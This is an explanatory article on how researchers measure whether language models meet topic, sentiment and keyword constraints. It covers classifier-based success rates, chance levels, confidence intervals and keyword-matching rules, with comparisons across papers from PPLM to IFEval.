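# Measuring whether language models follow topic, sentiment and keyword constraints

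## What is being measured, and where does the measure come from?

Controlled text generation is the task of producing text that meets stated requirements. A user may want a sentence on a certain topic, a review with a certain sentiment, or a story that uses certain words. Language models do this with varying reliability, so researchers use automatic tests to measure the success rate, which is the percentage of outputs that meet the requirements.

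Suppose a model is told to "Write a sentence about astronomy" and returns "Through a small telescope, Saturn's rings look like a pair of handles." Any reader would say the sentence complies, but no reader wants to judge thousands of sentences from a dozen models. The usual test therefore uses a classifier, a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as astronomy, medicine, sport and law. The sentence passes if the classifier picks astronomy and fails otherwise, regardless of what a human reader would think.

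The wording of the instruction follows a template from Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*. They counted a success when the predicted class was identical to the requested one. Topic, sentiment and required keywords together make up what they call content constraints: requirements on what a text says, as opposed to its length or its grammar. The score is a simple fraction:

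success rate = outputs that pass ÷ outputs checked

If a model writes 200 sentences about astronomy and the classifier accepts 150 of them, the success rate is 75%. Some papers call this rate accuracy or constraint satisfaction rate. It depends on the classifier as well as the model being tested. A classifier that tends to mistake astronomy for physics will lower the rate even if the sentences stay the same.

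### Exact checks and judged checks

Keyword constraints are the easiest to check. If the instruction asks for a sentence with the words "telescope", "ring" and "night", a few lines of code can search the output for them. Someone first has to decide on the matching rules, such as whether "rings" counts as "ring", but after that every program that applies the rules will give the same answer.

No fixed rule determines a text's topic or sentiment. "Galileo stood trial in Rome in 1633" could be classed as astronomy, history or religion. "Mercury is in retrograde, so sign nothing" uses astronomical terms but is about astrology. "Great, another sequel" is praise or a complaint, depending on who wrote it. Careful readers can disagree about all three, and a classifier's output depends on the labelled examples it was trained on.

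In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) point out that researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then apply them to continuations of news or chat. For constraints on the number of words or sentences, they used standard language-processing software to count instead of a classifier.

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), makes a similar division between hard control, which is linguistic, and soft control, which is semantic. The survey also calls hard control "content control", but this does not match "content constraint" as Sun and colleagues use it, because the survey 
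counts topic and sentiment as soft control. In a results table, a keyword score can mislead only through its matching rules, which anyone can inspect, whereas a topic or sentiment score includes a classifier's mistakes, and their size is unknown until someone compares the classifier's labels with human ones.

### Scoring the steering methods

Classifier checks predate the models that people now instruct in plain language. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, trained a generator of short film-review sentences in which one internal variable represented sentiment. They set the variable to positive or negative, generated 30,000 sentences, and labelled them with a separate sentiment classifier. The classifier's label matched the setting for 85.1% of the sentences, compared with 82.2% for a rival generator. The classifier was right on about 90% of a standard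 test set of review sentences, so the 85.1% is approximate. The comparison is more reliable because the same classifier scored both generators, and its mistakes would tend to affect both.

The recipe that many later papers took over comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, whose method goes by the name PPLM. They worked with a version of GPT-2 that has 345 million parameters. GPT-2 continues text and has had no training in obeying instructions, so they had to push it towards an attribute from outside. In symbols, they wanted to sample a text x given an attribute a, using

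p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

where p(x) comes from the language model and p(a | x) from a small "attribute model" that estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute. For topics the attribute model was a list of words, and for sentiment a classifier with a single layer.

Generation starts from a short opening such as "The potato". Before each new word, the method computes how to change GPT-2's stored internal activations to raise the attribute model's score, then shifts them slightly in that direction. A second term keeps the altered model close to the original so that the text stays fluent. GPT-2 then samples the next word. In one continuation steered towards negative sentiment, the potato is "a pretty bad idea" that can make you fat.

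To test sentiment control, Dathathri and colleagues generated three samples for each pairing of 15 openings with two target sentiments, or 90 texts per variant of the method. An external classifier trained on IMDB film reviews labelled the texts. The attribute model used for steering had been trained on a different dataset, which was a sensible precaution because text steered by a classifier will tend to score well on that same classifier. For unsteered GPT-2, 52.2% of texts were labelled with the target sentiment. Shifting the activations raised this to 64.4%, and adding a step that kept the best of several samples raised it to 78.8%. Human raters gave lower figures throughout.

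The starting point of 52.2% is close to the 50% that a batch of unsteered texts would average if scored against both targets, whatever the texts are about. The classifier has only two classes, so it labels every text either positive or negative, and each text passes for exactly one of the two targets.

PPLM had no automatic score for topic. People judged 420 texts per variant, spread over seven topics and 20 openings, and the share on topic rose from 11.1% without steering to 51.7% with the full method. Successors such as *CoCon* (Chan, Ong and colleagues, 2020) began scoring topic with a classifier. CoCon feeds a word or phrase, such as "politician" or "is perfect", into an extra layer of the same GPT-2 model. Its evaluation kept openings similar to PPLM's and a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB, and added a four-class topic classifier trained on HuffPost news. Plain GPT-2 scored 22.5%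 on topic, close to the 25% expected by chance, and CoCon scored 90.4%. On sentiment, they scored 50.0% and 98.9% respectively.

Such percentages also cannot be compared between the two papers. Both tested CTRL, a larger model trained with labels placed in front of its texts, and PPLM with selection among several samples. With Dathathri and colleagues' classifier, CTRL scored 96.6% on sentiment and PPLM 78.8%. In Chan and colleagues' table, CTRL scored 81.1% and PPLM 96.7%. Both classifiers were trained on IMDB reviews, but the samples differed as well as the classifiers, so it is hard to say what caused the reversal.

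*PREADD* (2023) still used this method. It took the first 32 tokens (word-pieces) of 2,000 IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative, and had a model continue each with the opposite sentiment. "Success" was again the share of continuations that a classifier fine-tuned on IMDB labeled with the desired sentiment. Part of the control signal, however, was now an English sentence stating that the text to follow "exhibits a very positive sentiment and/or opinion".

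### From steering to instructions

*Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced InstructCTG, which receives the constraint as an ordinary request and generates text in the usual way, without steering machinery. Training it required many pairs of constraints and compliant text, but hardly any existed, and paying people to write them would have been slow and expensive.

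Instead, they took existing sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and labelled each with constraints it already met, as if its writer had received them as instructions. For keywords, software picked out nouns and verbs, sampled some of them and reduced them to their dictionary forms. For sentiment, they trained a classifier on positive and negative sentences from Amazon reviews and neutral ones from C4. Neutral sentences made up 90% of the training data, since most web text has no marked sentiment. They then ran the classifier over more of C4 and kept the sentences it labelled positive or negative with high confidence. They labelled topics in the same way, using a dataset of Wikipedia and arXiv categories.

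Zhou and colleagues then used templates to turn the labels into requests. They put "Write something with positive sentiment" before a sentence labelled positive, and a request to use the extracted keywords before a sentence that had them. This produced a million training pairs for each broad type of constraint. They used these pairs to fine-tune T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many tasks phrased as prompts. Half of the training examples also included five demonstrations of the same kind of constraint.

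The evaluation of InstructCTG scored keywords by exact match and used a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge topic and sentiment. InstructCTG reached 97.5% on keywords, about level with the best method that enforces keywords during generation (97.9%), and ran more than four times as fast. On the group of constraints that includes topic and sentiment, it reached 88.2%, compared with 82.8% for the better of two steering methods.

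That second figure calls for some caution because two choices, neither of them unusual, tend to raise it. A RoBERTa-based classifier had also selected the training sentences, so the model learned from texts that a classifier of the same family had already classified with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues then used the success rate to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

The results on political slant, a constraint held out of training, are better evidence that the wording itself helped. Given a plain-language request and a few examples, InstructCTG satisfied this constraint 83.4% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a version trained without the natural-language phrasing.

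Sun and colleagues reused the plain-language requests and gave them to general models, such as ChatGPT, that had not been specially trained to follow the constraints. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (2024) introduced the CoDI-Eval benchmark, which extended the approach to nine sentiment classes, including six basic emotions, and to instructions that pair a sentiment with a topic.

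By then prompting had become both simpler and more effective than steering. Ashok and Póczos compared prompting with several steering methods on models of about seven billion parameters, and had people rate the texts from 1 to 10. When the task was to continue an opening as world news, a plain prompt scored 7.89. On the same model, FUDGE, which reweights each possible next word by a classifier's prediction of whether the finished text will comply, scored 7.14. Text written by the paper's first author scored 7.84. Prompting also did best on most of their other tasks.

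This history changed what people take the score to mean. In the PPLM and CoCon papers, most rows of the results table are ways of steering one fixed GPT-2 model. GPT-2 received only the words "The potato", with no instruction to follow, so a high score was credited to the steering method. In Sun and colleagues' table, the rows are mostly language models, all given the same request. Sun and colleagues present the success rate as a measure of "how well LLMs can follow the content constraints" and explain the differences by instruction tuning, examples in the prompt and model capacity.

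The classifier is still given a text and a target class, but never the instruction. This was mostly good enough for a steering paper, because its claim rested on the difference between two scores, and errors from a shared classifier partly cancel in a difference. The claim that a model follows nine in ten topic instructions rests on the score itself, so every classifier error counts in full, as does every text that would have passed without the instruction. In Ashok and Póczos's world-news task, continuations from prompts that didn't mention world news already scored 6.79 out of 10, and asking for world news added 1.1 points.

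## How is a success rate computed for topic and sentiment?

Sun and colleagues gave the same test to five language models from 2023 and to three smaller systems trained for the task. The success rate depends on the test's list of classes, the prompt for each class, the classifier and the rule for passing.

### From prompt to percentage

The topics come from M2D2, a collection of Wikipedia pages and academic papers that Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) sorted into 22 broad domains and 145 narrower ones. Sun and colleagues used ten of the broad domains, including health, history, society, technology, arts and science. For sentiment, they used the ratings of Amazon reviews, from one to five stars.

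The topic prompt is the one-line request for "a sentence about" the topic. For sentiment, the model receives "Write an Amazon review with 2 star about a random thing", plus a note that one star is the most negative rating and five the most positive. The zero-shot prompts end there, while the few-shot prompts add five examples per class, each pairing an input with a suitable output.

Sun and colleagues then used GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, to classify each text. They put five labelled examples per category in its prompt, 50 for the ten topics and 25 for the five ratings, but did not train it for the task. A text passes only if the category GPT-3.5 assigns matches the requested one, so a near miss counts as a failure.

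Near misses are likely where topics overlap. The sentence about Galileo's trial, for instance, could be labelled history or science. When Reid and colleagues built M2D2, they kept pages that belong to more than one topic out of their test sets, such as the Wikipedia page on biotechnology, which belongs to both natural science and technology. Sun and colleagues' procedure doesn't filter out generated sentences that fit more than one topic.

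Some of the domains are also odd topics for a sentence. M2D2 has eleven Wikipedia domains, including "General reference" and "Human activities". If all ten topics come from those eleven, they must include at least one of these two.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of texts that passed. If a cell has two numbers, the first is the zero-shot score and the second is the few-shot score.

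| System | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | 68.9 | 83.7 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 63.4 | 76.5 |
| T5 (3 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 67.3 | 83.9 |
| LLaMA-7B | 45.3 → 63.5 | 58.4 → 85.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | 58.9 → 65.2 | 78.4 → 86.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 61.0 → 65.8 | 80.5 → 87.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 61.9 → 66.0 | 81.0 → 87.7 |
| ChatGPT | 66.4 → 88.4 | 84.5 → 90.3 |

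Diffusion-LM is a steering method that starts from random noise and refines it into text over many steps, while a classifier trained for the task pushes each step towards the requested class. Sun and colleagues treat it as the strong baseline from before instructed models.

They write that ChatGPT is competitive without examples, that it outperforms Diffusion-LM "by a large margin", and that examples improve it further. This order suggests that the large margin refers to the zero-shot scores, but there is no such margin on topic or sentiment. Zero-shot ChatGPT is 2.5 points below Diffusion-LM on topic, where it is also slightly below the fine-tuned T5, and 0.8 points above Diffusion-LM on sentiment. Its only clear zero-shot lead is on keywords, at about four points. The claim is correct when the prompt includes examples, with ChatGPT leading by 19.5 points on topic and 6.6 on sentiment.

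The sentiment scores look surprisingly high compared with how well a classifier predicts star ratings from customers' reviews. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the corpus used in the sentiment test, also describes a classifier trained on 200,000 of its English reviews. The classifier predicted the customer's rating correctly 56.5% of the time from the review body alone, and 63.3% of the time when it also had the title and product category. By contrast, GPT-3.5 recovered the requested rating from 84.5% of ChatGPT's zero-shot reviews.

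Part of the gap may be that GPT-3.5 is a better classifier than a 110-million-parameter model from 2020. The generated reviews are probably also easier to classify. Customers don't always write down all their reasons for giving four stars, whereas a model asked for a four-star review can make the rating clear in the text, as in "Great blender, though the lid is a bit loose." Sun and colleagues did not run real reviews through their classifier. If they had, and the customers had scored 60%, ChatGPT's 84.5% would mean that the model writes typical four-star reviews more consistently than four-star reviewers do.

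### Instruction tuning, examples and capacity

The evidence for Sun and colleagues' three explanations (instruction tuning, examples in the prompt and model capacity) is uneven.

Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses. Alpaca is LLaMA-7B after such training, so comparing the two isolates its effect fairly well. Without examples in the prompt, Alpaca leads by 13.6 points on topic and 20 on sentiment. With examples, it leads by less than two points on each. Sun and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly adapts a model to the way people phrase requests and adds little capability. The results fit this conclusion, because an untuned model continues a document and may follow "Write a sentence about history" with another writing exercise, unless a few examples show what should come next.

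Few-shot examples help every model on both constraints. ChatGPT's topic gain is unusually large, at 22 points, compared with four to seven for Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon. On sentiment, ChatGPT's gain of 5.8 points is the smallest of the five. Ten of the thirteen topic scores in the table lie between 61 and 69, including those of all three trained systems. Only few-shot ChatGPT scores above that range.

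The topic names may explain this. If several topics are vague or overlap, a model given only the name will write many sentences that are on topic but receive a neighbouring label, which would limit quite different systems to similar scores. Examples show where the boundaries between topics lie, and perhaps only ChatGPT could infer those boundaries from them. If so, its extra 22 points come largely from learning the labelling scheme, and it may have stayed on topic just as well without examples. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the examples given to the models overlapped with those given to the classifier, which would matter a good deal here. Pass rates for each topic would help test this explanation, because if it is right, the gain should be largest on the vague topics.

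The case for capacity is the weakest, because no two rows of the table differ only in size. ChatGPT also differs from the 7-billion-parameter models in training data and tuning, and OpenAI had not published its size. The zero-shot topic scores don't support a simple effect of size either, since a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than ChatGPT. A proper test would compare several sizes of one model family trained in the same way.

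### A classifier from the same company

A further complication for ChatGPT's scores is that the classifier is a closely related model. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT as part of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. Several later studies found that language models used as judges can favour models from their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to score their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on objective yes-or-no criteria, which are closer to a pass rule. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises that study's result as a preference for the same family.

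Those judges were told what each text was supposed to achieve, but GPT-3.5 only had to name a category and was not told which one Sun and colleagues had requested. A general preference for ChatGPT's prose therefore could not raise the score.

Shared associations could still raise ChatGPT's success rate. If both models associate vaccines with health more than with science, ChatGPT will tend to write about vaccines when the topic is health, and GPT-3.5 will tend to label the result as health. There is some evidence against a large effect. GPT-3.5 also classified ChatGPT's outputs in the zero-shot test, and ChatGPT still scored below Diffusion-LM on topic. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints, which don't reveal the writing style of whoever chose them. When the models did not know who had chosen a set, they showed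 no preference for their own choices.

The direct test would be to label the same texts with another developer's classifier and see whether ChatGPT's lead shrinks. That requires the texts, which Sun and colleagues promised to release in December 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *llm-controlgen* (2023), an outside copy of the project's code page last updated in October 2024, includes the promise but not the texts.

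### Chance level

A score of 60% is poor if there are two classes and fairly good if there are ten. The chance level is the success rate of a generator that ignores the request. It depends on how often each class comes up as a request and as a label:

chance level = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₖqₖ

Here k is the number of classes, r is the share of requests for a class, and q is the share of texts that the classifier puts in that class. If the requests are split equally among the classes, each r is 1/k. The q values add up to 1, so the chance level is 1/k, even if the classifier labels nearly everything as technology.

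If requests are spread evenly across the classes, the success rate expected by chance is 10% for Sun and colleagues' ten topics, 20% for their five ratings, 50% for the steering papers' positive-or-negative tests, and about 11% for the nine sentiment classes in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*. An uneven spread can raise this rate. If 70% of the requests in a two-class test are for positive text, a model that writes only positive text will score 70%.

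A simple correction shows how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a system has covered:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

PPLM, from the steering era, scores 78.8% on two sentiment classes, and zero-shot Alpaca scores 78.4% on five. Corrected for the number of classes, these nearly equal scores become 58% and 73%. Zero-shot ChatGPT's corrected scores are 63% on topic and 81% on sentiment, which leaves the gap between them at about 18 points. The correction doesn't account for how hard the classes are to tell apart, so it is no substitute for using the same test.

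Because star ratings are ordered, a model can score far above the 20% expected by chance without distinguishing all five ratings. Suppose a model can write bad, middling and good reviews, but doesn't distinguish one star from two or four from five. If the classifier chooses randomly within each pair, the model will succeed half the time on those four ratings and every time on three stars, or 60% overall. LLaMA's zero-shot score of 58.4% is close to that.

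The pass rule also treats all misses alike. A text requested at five stars fails whether the classifier predicts four stars or one. For this reason, Keung and colleagues recommend reporting the mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between the true and the predicted rating. When their own classifier saw only the body of the review, it was off by about half a star on average, although it predicted the exact rating only 56.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues could have computed the mean absolute error from the requested and predicted ratings.

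### Sampling error

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second run of the same test would give a slightly different percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a share p of n independent outputs passes, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For a score of 85% on 500 outputs, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500), or 1.6 percentage points. The interval therefore extends about 3 points either way, from 82% to 88%. With 100 outputs it would be 7 points either way, and with 5,000 it would be 1.

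Sun and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or the number of topic and sentiment outputs. Papers often omit such intervals. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Elsewhere in their paper, Sun and colleagues used 100 samples per setting to test word counts and 1,000 test openings per dataset for stories, so 500 outputs is a reasonable guess for illustration.

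The error of a difference between two systems is larger than that of either score:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Zero-shot ChatGPT scored 2.5 points below Diffusion-LM on topic. With 500 outputs per system, that difference would have a margin of error of 5.8 points, and reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 2,700 outputs per system. The table therefore can't show that zero-shot ChatGPT was worse than Diffusion-LM on topic, only that it had no large lead. Few-shot ChatGPT's lead of 19.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, is far too large to be sampling noise of this kind.

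When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise comparison. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, much of the noise cancels. This method requires the individual results, which a table of averages does not provide.

All of this assumes that the outputs are independent. Sun and colleagues have ten topics and five ratings, with one zero-shot prompt for each, so 500 topic sentences would be 50 answers to each of ten prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to pass or fail together. For example, if the classifier confuses society with human activities, it may reject most of the 50 sentences about society. Sun and colleagues noticed in their word-count test that free generation without a given opening "lack[s] diversity",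 and their topic prompt gives no opening. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes the most likely words even more likely.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one. For groups of equal size m and within-group correlation ρ, it is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the simple error. With 50 sentences per topic and a correlation of just 0.1, the factor is 2.4, so an interval of ±3 points widens to more than ±7.

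Whether this adjustment is needed depends on what the score is used to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. If the claim covers only these ten topics, the simple interval is wide enough, and may even be too wide. The adjustment is needed for a claim about following topic instructions in general, because the sample is then only ten topics, and more sentences about the same ten add little precision.

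The simple interval is also unreliable in small tests and for success rates near 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval, computed from 100 items, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If all 100 outputs pass, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if no failure were possible. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from about 96% to 100% in that case. The problem near 100% matters more as models improve and their scores rise.

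None of these intervals accounts for the classifier's mistakes. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the share of texts that GPT-3.5 would pass, but that share can differ from the share a careful reader would pass. In simulations, Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests run directly on a judge's scores produce too many false positives. High agreement between the judge and human raters did not remove the problem, even for pass-or-fail scores.

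## How is the use of required keywords checked?

A keyword check needs no classifier, but scores can still differ widely between papers because researchers choose their own rules for what counts as a match and how to add up the matches.

Keyword coverage is the average share of the required keywords that appear in a text. The all-keywords rate is the share of texts that contain every required keyword, and the at-least-one rate is the share that contain at least one. A text with three of its four required keywords scores 75% for coverage and counts toward the at-least-one rate but not the all-keywords rate.

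Exact matching accepts a keyword only in the form the instruction gives, while lemma matching accepts any inflected form. In lemma matching, a program called a lemmatiser reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so that "threw" becomes "throw", and the check compares lemmas.

Suppose the keywords are "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and a model writes "The dog caught the frisbee its owner threw".

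| Matching rule | Keywords found | Coverage | At least one | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | dog, frisbee | 50% | pass | fail |
| Lemma | dog, frisbee, catch, throw | 100% | pass | pass |

Most readers would say the sentence uses all four words, so lemma matching is the better rule here. Exact matching makes more sense for a product name or a legal term. Either way, the program should match whole words, or it will find "ring" inside "string".

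### CommonGen and sentences that make sense

In *CommonGen*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) used these four keywords to introduce a task that many later tests have borrowed. Their dataset has 35,141 sets of three to five common nouns and verbs. They chose words that occur together in captions of photographs and videos, so that each set would fit an everyday scene. The model has to describe such a scene in one sentence, using all the words in any inflected form.

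Lin and colleagues measured coverage with lemma matching. The human-written sentences covered 99.33% of the keywords, and the best model, a version of BART fine-tuned on the task, covered 97.35%.

Coverage doesn't measure whether a sentence makes sense. "The dog throws the frisbee and the man catches it" has all four keywords and would score 100%. So Lin and colleagues also had five graduate students compare sentences from six models for plausibility, using 100 keyword sets that all six had covered. ConstLeven, an editing model with built-in keyword constraints, had 94.51% coverage on the full test, but its sentence ranked first for only 3.2% of the 100 sets. GPT-2 had 79.09% coverage and ranked first for 21.5%.

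The evaluation also used SPICE, an automatic score that compares the objects and relations in a sentence with those in human-written ones. People scored 52.43 and the best model scored 28.86. The models were therefore close to people in using the required words, but much further behind in describing a likely scene with them.

### From coverage to complete texts

Sun and colleagues took their keywords from CommonGen and asked each model to "Write a sentence using the following keywords". The table shows the keyword coverage they reported, in per cent, with zero-shot and few-shot scores for the prompted models.

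| System | Keyword coverage |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-LM | 93.2 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 88.9 |
| T5 (3 billion parameters, fine-tuned) | 94.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 83.5 → 93.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 91.2 → 94.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.6 → 94.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 92.1 → 94.2 |
| ChatGPT | 97.3 → 98.1 |

Sun and colleagues report keyword scores beside those for topic and sentiment, but the keyword scores include partial credit. A text with three of its four keywords scores 75%, while a text on the wrong topic scores zero. ChatGPT's zero-shot scores of 97.3 on keywords and 66.4 on topic therefore don't show how much easier it is to include keywords than to stay on topic.

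A user who asks for four words usually wants all four. If a model includes each keyword with probability c, and misses are independent, the chance that a text has all k keywords is

all-keywords rate = cᵏ

If a model includes each of four required keywords 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 92% of its texts (0.98⁴) will contain all four. On the same assumption, ChatGPT's few-shot coverage of 98.1% would mean that 93% of its texts contain all four, and its zero-shot coverage of 97.3% would mean 90%. LLaMA's zero-shot coverage of 83.5% would mean only 49%.

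Misses may not be independent, but coverage still sets limits on the all-keywords rate:

1 − k(1 − c) ≤ all-keywords rate ≤ c

If texts contain 98% of their four required keywords on average, between 92% and 98% of the texts must contain all four. The share is lowest when each incomplete text lacks only one keyword and highest when each lacks all four. At LLaMA's 83.5% coverage, the share could be anywhere from 34% to 83.5%, so coverage this low leaves it very uncertain.

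Sun and colleagues don't state their matching rule, but they probably matched lemmas. Their fine-tuned T5 scored 94.8%, close to the 95.29% that Lin and colleagues' largest T5 scored with lemma matching. Exact matching would have produced a much lower score, because people inflect most of their verbs when describing a scene, and a model trained on their sentences will do the same.

### Why LLaMa2 scored so much lower

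In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reported far lower keyword scores for general models. Of the 12 systems they compared, they tested two general models and two specialised systems on seven sets of four keywords. The scores in the table are percentages. The first two use exact matching, and the third uses lemma matching.

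| System | At least one | All keywords | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable BART | 100 | 100 | 98.9 |
| BOLT | 99.0 | 26.7 | 64.7 |
| LLaMa2 70B, zero-shot | 89.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| LLaMa2 70B, few-shot | 62.5 | 17.7 | 39.6 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 63.6 | 28.8 | 46.1 |
| Falcon 40B, few-shot | 77.1 | 27.0 | 53.3 |

Zero-shot LLaMa2 used at least one keyword in 89.8% of its texts but all four in only 27.6%. The same texts can therefore look like a near success or a clear failure, depending on which rate a paper reports. BOLT and Controllable BART also have nearly the same at-least-one rate, although their all-keywords rates are 73 percentage points apart.

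LLaMa2's 57.9% lemma coverage is the closest equivalent to Sun and colleagues' measure. ChatGPT's 97.3% is about 70 points higher than LLaMa2's all-keywords rate of 27.6%. Using lemma coverage instead of the all-keywords rate narrows the gap by about 30 points, and the other 40 come from differences in the task and the model.

The task probably matters more. LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model with no instruction tuning, had 83.5% coverage in Sun and colleagues' test, where it could choose any scene that suited the words. Lorandi and Belz fixed each text's opening as well as its keywords, taking the openings from the PPLM tests, web pages, stories and captions. A model might have to begin with "The potato" and then use "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield" in at most 100 tokens. They asked for a text "with" the keywords but did not state that every one must appear.

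*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* also tested LLaMa2 70B on keywords, but without a fixed opening. The model followed 67.2% of the keyword instructions. The test took its keywords from CommonGen, matched them by lemma and gave no credit for partial success. Half of the instructions involved excluded or alternative words, so the comparison with Lorandi and Belz's test is rough, but it also suggests that the task lowered the model's score in their test.

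Their results also show that missed keywords tend to occur in the same texts. At 57.9% coverage, LLaMa2 would have used all four keywords in about 11% of texts if misses were independent, but it did so in 27.6%, even with the stricter matching rule. Falcon's zero-shot texts had all four keywords 28.8% of the time and none 36.4% of the time, so the model seems to have often either followed the whole list or ignored it. If Sun and colleagues' models behaved similarly, their all-keywords rates were higher than the independence formula gives.

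Controllable BART's perfect score is due in large part to its design. It treats the opening and the keywords as a rough draft, then revises it by inserting and replacing words while trying to keep the keywords. Its text was less fluent than zero-shot LLaMa2's, scoring 9.7 compared with 13.2. This fluency score is based on the probability that two language models assign to a text, adjusted for length and rare words.

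Lorandi and Belz averaged the at-least-one rate, the all-keywords rate and two versions of lemma coverage into a single keyword score. BOLT's score is 64.1%, but the separate measures are more useful because the average is neither a share of texts nor a share of keywords.

### Lemmatiser errors

Controllable BART's texts contained every keyword exactly as written, yet lemma matching found only 98.9% of them. An exact match should also count as a lemma match, so Lorandi and Belz suspect the lemmatiser caused the discrepancy.

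A lemmatiser often has to guess a word's part of speech. In "He left his saw in the shed", "saw" is a noun and should stay as it is. If the program mistakes it for a verb, it will change it to "see", and the keyword "saw" will appear to be missing. Lorandi and Belz's second version of lemma coverage accepts additional possible lemmas for each word. Controllable BART scored 100% on this version, and the other systems scored between one and about two points higher than on the first.

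An error of one percentage point hardly affects a score of 58%, but it would account for more than half of the missing keywords when ChatGPT scores 98.1%. Someone needs to read the failures before treating a small difference between such high scores as real.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), which also used CommonGen, avoids the guess by listing acceptable forms of each keyword and counting the keyword if any of them appears. This can cause the opposite error. If the list for "see" includes "saw", a sentence about a carpenter's saw will pass.

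### Excluded and alternative keywords

An instruction may also forbid a word or ask for one of two words. The CoDI-Eval benchmark has 500 instructions of these kinds and 500 that simply require keywords. Before matching, it lemmatises the keywords and the text and converts them to lower case. In the zero-shot test, GPT-4 followed 86.2% of the 1,000 instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo 80.1% and LLaMA-7B 43.9%.

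Lemma matching makes a required word easier to include but a forbidden word harder to avoid. If the instruction forbids "throw", a text with "threw" fails under lemma matching but passes under exact matching. When an instruction asks for either of two words, evaluators also have to decide whether a text with both passes.

Checks for forbidden words have a further problem, because a text that ignores the instruction will often pass. Few sentences about astronomy contain "frisbee", even when the instruction doesn't forbid it. A score that combines required and forbidden words therefore depends on the proportion of each. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) includes a harder version, in which the forbidden word comes from the instruction itself. A model asked to explain how telescopes work without using "telescope" is less likely to pass by accident.

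Some tests give partial credit instead. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, a text scores 1 if it has no forbidden words, 0.7 if it has one, 0.1 if it has two and 0 if it has more. The check counts "cats" as a use of "cat". An average of 0.7 could mean that every text had one forbidden word, or that 70% of texts had none and the rest had three or more, so the average is a poor measure of how many texts complied.

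### IFEval and its successors

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, made program-based checks a standard test of instruction following. It has about 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, including length and format as well as keywords. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists its four keyword checks:

- The text includes every required keyword.
- A word appears the requested number of times.
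- The text avoids every forbidden word.
- A letter appears the requested number of times.

Each prompt comes with the names of the checks that apply and the values they need, such as the list of keywords or the required count. The program runs those checks on the response. *IndicIFEval* (2026) keeps this format for 14 Indic languages. Matching rules need more care in a new language because languages inflect words differently.

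*GAPO* (2025) describes two ways to combine IFEval's results. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that the responses follow, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose responses follow every instruction. Keyword coverage and the all-keywords rate are related in the same way. However, IFEval gives no partial credit within a single keyword instruction, so a response with three of four required words fails that instruction.

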